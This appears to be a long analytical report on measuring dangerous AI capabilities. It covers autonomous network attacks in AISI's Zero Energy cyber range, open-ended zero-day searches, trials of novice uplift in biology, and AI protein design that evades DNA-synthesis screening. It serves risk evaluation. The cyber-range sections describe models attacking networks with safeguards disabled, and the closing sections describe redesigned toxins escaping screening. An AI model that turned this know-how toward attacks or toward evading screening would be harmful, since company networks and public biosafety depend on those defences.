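Attacks on companies usually involve more than one program. To test whole attacks, AISI builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Experts arranged the weaknesses in its earlier ranges so that each one led to the next. An agent could therefore succeed only by finding a route the designers already knew.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range with no intentionally planted attack route. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps to represent a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, protected by measures including encrypted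 or signed internal traffic and software on each machine that monitors for attacks. The agents started with a network connection but no passwords. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) rates as Critical for cyber capability, succeeded in all 11 that it completed. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

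AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cybersecurity test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. The people who designed and reviewed the network's defences had badly underestimated what a model could find, which supports the argument that evaluators overlook routes of attack.

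No solution had been published, so the agents could not have recalled one, and AISI had switched off internet access. The agents analysed how the network's systems communicated, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

The disadvantage of a range without a known solution is that nobody knows whether it can be solved until a model solves it. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's failures could have meant that it was weak or that the network was secure. Because the newer models succeeded, we know that the network had a way in and that GPT-5.6 Sol could not find it.

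GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show that a score on listed flaws can be a poor predictor of success in attacking a whole network. The model scored 78.5% on ExploitBench but never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and succeeded every time. In ExploitBench, the agent is told which flaw to use, but in Zero Energy it must find and combine a series of weaknesses. A reader who took 78.5% as the rough chance of a successful attack on a company's network would have greatly overestimated GPT-5.6 Sol on this one.

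### What Zero Energy left out

Several test conditions made the attack easier. The most serious was a misconfigured router, which let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so they effectively began inside the company. AISI plans to correct this and to test agents from both inside and outside the network.

The mistake is also an example of the problem Zero Energy was meant to study. Experts designed the network, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, but it still had a weakness nobody intended. Real networks have such weaknesses too. In another exercise, AISI staff spent two weeks using AI models to search a test copy of the institute's own research platform for vulnerabilities. They found a previously unknown mistake in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

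Zero Energy also had no person or AI system to investigate alerts or shut the agent out, only protective software that ran automatically. A 15-hour attack would give a good security team time to notice it. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the systems' security updates dated from before September 2026.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the result applies to an attacker who has a model without safeguards or has found a way around them, known as a jailbreak. OpenAI reports that in its jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

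Other conditions may have made the attack harder than usual. Zero Energy was small and tidy, with no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that many companies still run. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks without human help. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes his warning that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

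Twenty-three successes on one network show that the two models can attack that network reliably, but they count as only one case for estimating the share of all networks the models could break into.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This suggests that strong defences still matter. In tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

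The evasion scores help explain why the two models performed so differently on Zero Energy. The newer model was much better at finding a way through a network but hardly better at hiding, and the Zero Energy runs included no defenders to hide from. The gap between the models might have been smaller with a security team on duty, but these results can't show by how much.

Earlier agents had more trouble with whole attacks. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network, but it got stuck partway through another range. AISI's ranges at that time lacked many security features of real networks. In July, AISI still listed active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts as missing. Zero Energy added defensive tools. These results show quick progress against stronger passive defences, but attacks on a network with people defending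 it remain largely untested.

### New flaws of familiar kinds

Most of the zero-days that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, which programmers have understood for decades, and the exploits use established techniques. Some people might object that these models have therefore found new examples of old mistakes and have not invented a new kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues accept this description but reply that "Most humans who find and then exploit vulnerabilities do not develop novel techniques either".

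Familiar kinds of flaw can still be dangerous. A company that has installed every security update has fixed the flaws its suppliers know about, but a new flaw of the same kind can still let an attacker in. How well a benchmark can measure this danger depends on what models can find. If they find only new examples of familiar flaws, a benchmark of old examples at least tests the right kinds of skill, and fresh tasks of the same kind should give a fair estimate of how often a model will succeed. If models can discover new kinds of attack, evaluators don't know what tasks to write.

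The published searches are poorly suited to finding new kinds of flaw. CyberGym covers memory errors in C and C++ programs because a sanitizer can detect them automatically. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors for similar reasons, and because they had experience with them. A sanitizer reports only the kinds of error it was built to recognise. If a model discovered a new kind, the sanitizer would probably miss it, and the testers might count the attempt as a failure.

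Anthropic also looked beyond memory errors, and Mythos Preview found many logic flaws, in which a program works as written but breaks its own security rules, for example by letting someone log in without a password. No tool can confirm these as reliably as memory errors, because the program doesn't crash and someone has to decide what it was supposed to do. Searches limited to crashes therefore miss part of what the model can find, though logic flaws are a familiar category and so aren't evidence that it can invent new kinds of attack.

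A model can also combine familiar parts into an attack that no benchmark lists. Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape from a web browser's protections. If attackers know 100 basic techniques, they can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations would be useless, but a benchmark that tested each technique separately would test none of them. Zero Energy tests this kind of combination, and the agents' success there is stronger evidence about unlisted attacks than success on another list of individual bugs would be.

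Carlini and colleagues distinguish barriers that an attacker cannot easily get past from measures that mainly make an attack tedious. They expect the second kind to offer much less protection against models that can repeat the same steps at large scale. A known method of attack would then become more dangerous without any new discovery, and a benchmark that has always included the method may give little warning.

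### Finds without a denominator

A benchmark score is a fraction, such as 20 bugs found out of 100, but an open-ended search produces only a count because nobody knows how many flaws the program contains. A model that finds 25 zero-days may have found nearly all of the program's flaws or a tiny share. Researchers can divide the count by other quantities, but each resulting ratio measures something other than the share of flaws found.

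| Search | Finds | Available comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, open-source projects | 25 zero-days | 1,748 programs searched |
| Mythos Preview, OpenBSD | several dozen findings | about 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| Mythos Preview, open-source projects | 10 cases of complete control | about 7,000 entry points, one run each |
| Mythos Preview, known Firefox flaws | 181 working exploits | about 250 attempts |
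| Opus 4.6, Firefox | 14 high-severity flaws | almost a fifth of the number fixed in 2025 |

Mythos Preview's ten cases of complete control amount to about 0.14% of the 7,000 entry points. Nobody knows how many of those entry points had a flaw that would allow complete control, so the percentage can't be read as a benchmark score, where it would look negligible. The Firefox exploit test can produce a meaningful success rate because the model was given flaws already known to exist. For the same reason, it measures only how well the model exploits flaws, not how well it finds them.

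The last row comes from *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them as high-severity. Comparing the model's finds with a year of finds by everyone else makes the count much easier to interpret, but it doesn't show what share of Firefox's remaining flaws the model found.

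The capture–recapture method described earlier can give a rough estimate of the total number of zero-days in the CyberGym search. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both found, so the estimate is 7 × 22 / 4, or about 39. Together the models found 25 different zero-days, which would leave about 14 undiscovered. The estimate is probably far too low, because both models tend to find the easiest bugs, which increases the overlap. It is also very imprecise, because it relies on only four shared bugs.

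A second estimate uses GPT-4.1's success rate on CyberGym, where it reproduced 3.5% of the bugs without a description. If the model also found 3.5% of the unreported flaws in the 431 projects, its 7 zero-days came from a total of about 200. The true total could be higher, because an automated tool had already found CyberGym's bugs, and the flaws that tool missed are probably harder to find.

Mythos Preview's later results fit the higher estimate better. It caused more than 600 crashes in about a thousand projects from the collection Wang and colleagues also used. Some of these crashes will share a cause, others will be harmless, and the two searches covered different versions of the software, but a total of 39 in 431 projects still looks too small. The 25 zero-days of 2025 were probably a small share of those present, and a stronger model could find many that GPT-5 had missed.

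## Trials with human novices in biology

An AI agent can attack a computer network by itself, but a person still has to do most of the laboratory work in biology. A model's test score therefore doesn't show how much the model would help a person in the laboratory. Two trials published in February 2026 instead tested human novices. Participants with AI models did far better at biology tasks on a computer than those with only the internet, but they were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks.

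### Two tests of practical biology

Much of the concern about novices came from models' high scores on written tests, especially the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and LAB-Bench. The full version of VCT, from the Massachusetts nonprofit SecureBio and several partners, has 322 questions. Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory and asks which factors to change. A harmless example might describe a culture of baker's yeast that has stopped growing and list possible causes, such as a lack of sugar or a flask that is too warm. The model has to pick every correct statement and no wrong ones. Flipping a coin for each statement would give the right answer 6% of the time on a question with four statements and 0.1% of the time on one with ten.

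High scores would be weak evidence of uplift if anyone could find the answers with a search engine. VCT therefore focuses on knowledge that virologists use in the laboratory but seldom write down, including how to interpret images. The experts who took it answered questions in their own specialties, with 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could search the web but not ask a colleague or an AI model. They averaged 22.1%, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, higher than 94% of the experts. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

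The research organisation FutureHouse published LAB-Bench in 2024. Like WMDP, it uses multiple-choice questions. It covers a wider range of research skills than VCT, including recalling the scientific literature, reading figures, searching databases, working with DNA sequences and finding errors in protocols. ProtocolQA, described earlier, is one of its parts. Some LAB-Bench questions are online in full, so a high score on it could more easily come from recall than a high score on VCT could. A successor, LABBench2, appeared in 2026. Cai describes many biology tests as close to saturation.

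### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. Most of the team works at Active Site, a research nonprofit. The team recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks' experience of the main methods. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

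Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI models. The team then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests.

The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials were low-risk and the virus could not reproduce by itself. They received goals without instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff grading the results did not know which group a sample came from.

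The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so, or 5.2% (95% interval, calculated from the counts, 2.0% to 12.6%). Five people without models did so, or 6.6% (2.8% to 14.5%). The table adds the success rates for single tasks that the team reports in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

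| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

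None of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where participants with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because attendance could have depended on how the work was going, and because the team made several comparisons.

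Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. That count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through. After seeing how few people had finished, the team combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is likely, but the data are compatible with none.

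Success depended heavily on the person. Given the internet group's success rate on each core task, about one of its 76 members would have completed all three if success at each task had been independent of success at the others, but five did. The earlier calculation of an attacker's chances multiplied the probabilities of three independent steps, which would underestimate the chances of the most able novices.

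### What experts had predicted

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. The 27% prediction is more than twice the upper end of the interval for that group. Virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%.

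The forecasters overestimated how well both the AI group and the internet group would do, so part of their error was underestimating how hard the work is for a beginner. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged, and 9 raised it.

### Why high test scores did not carry over

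Hong and colleagues suggest that tests such as VCT make the user's job look easier than it is. An expert has already written the question, with the relevant facts and the right technical terms. A novice in the lab has to notice what has gone wrong, describe it and recognise when the answer is mistaken.

Participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Two-fifths of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture may help a model find the problem. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not noticeably better at growing cells. Using the models more in the same way would therefore probably not have closed the gap, though using them more skilfully might have.

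A third possible cause is tacit knowledge, or unwritten practical skill. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives the example of pipetting, or moving small amounts of liquid. The result depends on the angle of the tip, the speed of the hand and the thickness of the liquid, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Video can show this kind of technique better than text can. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

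But tacit knowledge can't explain all of the results. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because students usually learn it from a mentor. This partly supports Brent and McKelvey's argument that biologists exaggerate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. People with models had no advantage in completing the DNA assembly, which requires a lot of planning on a computer. The models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

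Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to a November 2026 summary in Homeland Security Newswire, the analysis found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because even though a better model cannot give a beginner manual skill, it can stop recommending the wrong materials.

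### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer tasks, including VCT and LAB-Bench. Some earlier trials of how much models help people with biology had only 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Ten people with no scientific background, whose degrees were in subjects such as English and film, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between using several AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding task each, with or without models. Participants had an hour and a half for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

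Novices with models gave 4.16 times as many right answers for every wrong one as novices without them (an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On VCT it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. The 5.1% suggests that VCT is hard to answer by searching the internet, as intended, since novices with internet access did about as well as coin-flipping would on the shortest questions.

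Four of the task sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% on VCT, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. The experts did better on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The novices had the advantage of more time, with up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had at most 30. Extra time can't be the main reason for their success, because novices without models had just as long and did far worse.

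Models did not help on only one set, a long virology design task. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. If that explains the result, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from help with finding information. The team also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes the result harder to interpret.

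Models working alone often did better than the people using them. They scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, while novices using models scored 25.3% and 42.2%. About half the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Refusals probably weren't the main obstacle, because nearly 90% of participants gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

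On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, novices using models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. This is only weak evidence that people improve on a model's score, because the trial used just 18 of the test's questions. Some participants also discovered that the questions were online in full, and Zhang and colleagues ended that part of the study early. They kept LAB-Bench, for which participants could find only a few questions online, and asked people not to look at the answers. People, like models, can look up a benchmark's solutions, but they leave no transcript of commands for an auditor to check.

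### How both results can be right

The laboratory trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group.

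But statistical power does not fully explain why the two trials differ. If models had multiplied the odds of success in the laboratory by 4.16, as they did on the computer, completion would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, and a trial of this size would have had roughly a 90% chance of detecting that increase. The models' effect on finishing the core tasks was therefore very probably smaller than their effect on answering questions, but it may still have been large enough to matter.

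The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation. On a computer, a novice who copies a correct answer from a model has finished the task. In the laboratory, the novice still has to carry out that answer and many other instructions correctly, often over several days, and a single error can ruin the result.

Poor use of models limited people in both trials, but probably more so in the laboratory. A novice who doesn't know how to question a model can still score a point by submitting its answer to a VCT question. In the laboratory, the model depends on the novice's report of what happened, and a poor description can lead to poor advice even from a model capable of solving the problem.

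Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review both trials and conclude that models mainly help with digital tasks. They warn against comparing the two estimates directly, and recommend that researchers measure planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. They also suggest that complete beginners may not gain the most, because someone with university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. A trial of novices could therefore understate how much models help the people most likely to attempt an attack.

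### Why the gap is not evidence of recall

The laboratory result doesn't show that models had memorised the answers to VCT and LAB-Bench, because the gap would have appeared even if they had remembered nothing. When recall (m in the earlier formula) is zero, a model's VCT score accurately measures its skill on new questions of the same kind, but a novice may still be unable to turn the model's answers into a working experiment.

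Replacing old questions with new ones would correct for memorised answers but would not solve this problem. A model that has memorised a standard method for growing cells may still be very useful in the lab. Remembering a published protocol is a form of biological knowledge, and memorisation makes the score a misleading measure of that knowledge only when the model has memorised the benchmark's own answers.

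The models' mistakes with DNA assembly are more suggestive. Hong and colleagues had chosen these models partly for their scores on written questions about that kind of work, yet the models often gave novices wrong advice about it. The models could have scored well by recalling published answers, or the novices could have asked them incomplete questions. To find out, researchers could have an expert restate the novices' problems in full for the same models. If the models still failed, incomplete questions would not explain the mistakes. Researchers could then test for recall by comparing the models' scores on published and newly written questions.

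### What has changed since mid-2025

The best score on VCT has risen from 43.8% to about 60% since the trials began. If wrong advice held novices back in 2025, a repeat of the laboratory trial might find a larger benefit. Forecasters who had seen the first results expected only a small one. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

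Robots may also take over some of the manual lab work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a liquid-handling robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by o4-mini, a 2025 model. Someone using such a robot would need less of the skill that the novices lacked, but would still have to obtain the robot and set it up.

No trial of comparable size seems to have repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still relied on the trial with mid-2025 models for their conclusion about novices in the laboratory. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the study.

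### Ranking the evidence

Decisions about new models can't always wait for such a trial. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the available evidence on whether AI increases biological risk from weakest to strongest:

1. theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from past attempts to make weapons
2. tests of models on a computer, including VCT
3. trials that measure how much models help people with real laboratory work
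4. actual attacks or near misses that involved AI

The ranking has no separate place for demonstrations, such as a transcript of a model giving alarming advice. SecureBio regards demonstrations as a way to present evidence, not a substitute for it.

SecureBio compares computer tests to cell experiments in drug research, which are much cheaper than trials on patients but less conclusive. It acknowledges that leaked answers can inflate a score and that poor elicitation can depress one. Its main defence is that developers can quickly test every new model and, if one does badly despite a serious effort to get the best from it, be more confident that it poses no corresponding risk. SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument about speed is sound.

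Luca Righetti, another of the laboratory trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that AI companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. SecureBio emphasises the cost of trials, but Righetti considers skilled staff the scarcer resource, since four people had to work on this one for more than a year. He puts its cost at $1.9 million, less than his estimate of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, though well above the $0.4 million for VCT. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, and using benchmarks for the models released in between.

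Righetti also points out that developers can no longer get much reassurance from low scores, because models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks. The trial shows that high scores don't establish a large benefit to novices. For the strongest models, the tests in SecureBio's second tier are therefore least informative about what developers most need to know, which is how much a model would help a novice.

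A higher rank does not guarantee better evidence. A trial with too few participants, or the wrong ones, can miss a real danger, and SecureBio warns that readers may mistake such a result for proof of safety. Righetti adds that a trial may underestimate a model because participants are slow to learn to use it, or because other people later build better tools around it. He also considers trials with teams of experts essential but much harder to run. SecureBio expects that the first people to attempt an attack with AI would probably already have some laboratory experience.

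One reader of SecureBio's article argued that once a trial has shown that a model helps novices, later models presumably help at least as much, so the important question becomes whether their safeguards work. The same reader suggested an intermediate study in which people with and without models write a laboratory plan and a trusted practitioner tests it. This would cost less than training novices at the bench, but it would not test the physical skill that made the trial's tasks so difficult.

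SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", computer tests whose scores predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory. Researchers would identify the mistakes that held participants back, then test whether newer models still make them. Another reader objected that this requires many assumptions about whether better advice would have changed the outcome. To check those assumptions, researchers would have to compare test scores with laboratory results for several generations of models. By SecureBio's standard, only one laboratory trial so far has been large enough to use.

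## Design studies of biological and chemical agents that appear on no list

The laboratory trial with novices tested whether people could carry out established procedures. AI models can also help design molecules that nobody has made before, and most tests of dangerous capability don't cover this. Test writers usually start from lists of recognised agents, which don't include newly designed toxins, just as benchmarks of old software flaws don't include zero-days.

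### DNA orders and redesigned proteins

Safety screening also starts from lists. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which use software to compare each order with a database of sequences of concern, such as those with instructions for building proteins that are toxic or help viruses infect people. If an order's best match in the database is a sequence of concern, the software flags it. Otherwise the company can fill the order.

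*Beyond sequence similarity*, a 2026 paper on this kind of screening, explains that screening is supposed to rule out danger with high confidence but does so only for known sequences and close variants. Barnett and Thiergart make much the same objection to capability tests, that passing every check on a list is weak evidence about dangers that aren't on it. Screening can also overstate danger by flagging a harmless gene that comes from a regulated organism.

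Screening software is easier to check than a capability test, because researchers can send it sequences they have designed and count how many it flags. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI software to redesign harmful proteins on a computer. A redesigned protein has a different sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but may still do the same thing. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the team produced about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins. Four developers of screening software then tested their tools on the variants.

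The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that up to 100% of the variants of one toxin escaped detection. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann and colleagues, gives an average detection rate of 97% after the developers patched their software. Comparing the two figures directly would exaggerate the improvement, because the first is the worst result for a single toxin and the second is an average across tools.

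The 97% also covers only the variants that computer measures rated as more likely to work like the original protein. Leaving out the others makes sense if those measures are right, since a toxin that no longer works is harmless. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous.

The patches extended screening from known proteins to versions of them with altered sequences. A harmful protein unrelated to any of the 72 proteins would be harder to catch. In a comment collected by the Science Media Centre, an expert calls predicting such future proteins a significant challenge. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) argues that screening needs to move beyond lists of pathogens and will probably need AI tools. But it adds that researchers have confirmed the function of only some of the new proteins in a laboratory.

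Wittmann and colleagues also had to decide how much to publish. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes their solution, in which researchers apply to an independent organisation for access to the most sensitive data. This makes misuse less likely, but fewer people can check the results.

### Candidate toxic molecules in 2022

An earlier study started from a property, toxicity, rather than a list of agents to redesign. Fabio Urbina and colleagues used a drug-discovery company's software, which proposes molecules and predicts their effects. Drug designers use such predictions to avoid toxic compounds. For an international security conference, the team explored what would happen if someone used them to find toxic compounds instead.

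*Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) reports that the software generated 40,000 candidates in six hours. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), a podcast with two of the scientists, introduced the result as thousands of new biochemical weapons at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX. That description goes too far, because the candidates were structures on a computer with a predicted toxicity, and any of those predictions could be wrong.

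The study showed that a model can propose harmful-looking molecules much faster than experts can add them to a list. It did not establish how many of the molecules anyone could make, or whether they would be as toxic as predicted.

### Designs that worked in the laboratory

In later studies, researchers built what their models had designed, choosing harmless or medically useful targets. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes Evo, a model that learns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Researchers used Evo to design bacterial genes with a chosen function, and 17% to 50% of the designs worked, depending on the task. Many of the proteins did not resemble others with a similar function, and some resembled no known protein. A search for similar sequences can therefore miss a sequence that has the same function.

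Whole genomes are harder to design because many genes have to work together. King, Driscoll and colleagues, in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used Evo models to design genomes for bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on a well-studied phage that is harmless to people. McCarty, in *AI-Designed Phages*, reports that the team selected 302 designs and managed to build 285, of which 16 (5.6%) produced working phages.

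In April 2025, the US National Academy of Sciences said that AI tools could not yet design a self-replicating organism such as a virus from scratch. The phage genomes that appeared five months later don't quite refute this, because the researchers started from an existing virus. The working genomes were 93.0% to 98.8% identical to their closest relatives in the training data. One differed enough to count as a new species by the usual convention for phages, though that label makes it sound more novel than it is. *ADAPT*, a 2026 proposal for better detection of AI-designed pathogens, notes that existing screening would still recognise all of these genomes.

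The phages' behaviour also changed little. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* reports that all 16 grew on two related strains of bacteria but not on six others. A mixture of them did overcome bacteria that had become resistant to the original phage, which could be useful in medicine. Small differences could still make a design fail, as happened with one genome that was more than 99% identical to the original.

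Memorization is a problem in these studies too. With some prompts, the models reproduced the original phage's genome. The researchers could measure how much each design differed from the training data because those data are public.

### Protein design with GPT-6

Until recently, designing proteins required specialised models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins, most of medical interest. A laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for one target and only one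 was for another.

The 10.9% is the success rate of the whole process, not of GPT-6.2 alone. A specialised model turned GPT-6.2's shapes into amino-acid sequences, and other models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI acknowledges that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported higher rates, although the rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as binding.

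In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 received the shape of a protein and had to propose a new sequence for it. The experiment allows a rough comparison between known and unpublished shapes, like the earlier one between old and new hacking puzzles.

| What the researchers tested | Designs tested | Successes | Meaning of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phage genomes from Evo models | 285 | 16 (5.6%) | The phage infected bacteria |
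| New protein shapes from GPT-6.2 | 322 | 35 (10.9%) | The protein attached to its target |
| New sequences from GPT-6.2 for known proteins | 189 | 109 (58%) | The same |
| New sequences from GPT-6.2 for unpublished shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) | The same |

The difference between 58% and 13% may be due largely to the unpublished shapes being harder, rather than to memory. Success rates varied widely even among the known proteins, from 75 of 88 designs for one target to 8 of 59 (about 14%) for another. The lower rate is almost the same as the rate for the unpublished shapes.

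OpenAI offers better evidence that the model wasn't merely reproducing memorized sequences. For one unpublished protein shape, it proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. Across the whole experiment, 123 designs attached to their targets. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) reports that 38 of these shared only 30% to 50% of their sequence with the original protein. The model cannot have copied those 38 sequences from the original proteins, though it may have drawn on related ones.

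Some scientists are not convinced that language models have learned the underlying biology. They suspect that some results reproduce training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. OpenAI has not said which biological data it used, so these scientists can't settle the question as the phage researchers did. However, how the model produced a design matters less to an attacker than whether the design works.

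### Why a working design is not a weapon

In *A different shade of grey* (2022), a reply to the 2022 study, Chris von Csefalvay thought AI-designed chemical weapons very unlikely to become more than a theoretical threat. He points out that a prediction of toxicity doesn't show whether anyone could make the compound reliably and affordably. Many promising drugs fail because no one can, or because they behave differently in the body than in early tests. A weapon has further requirements, including suitable physical properties and a means of delivery.

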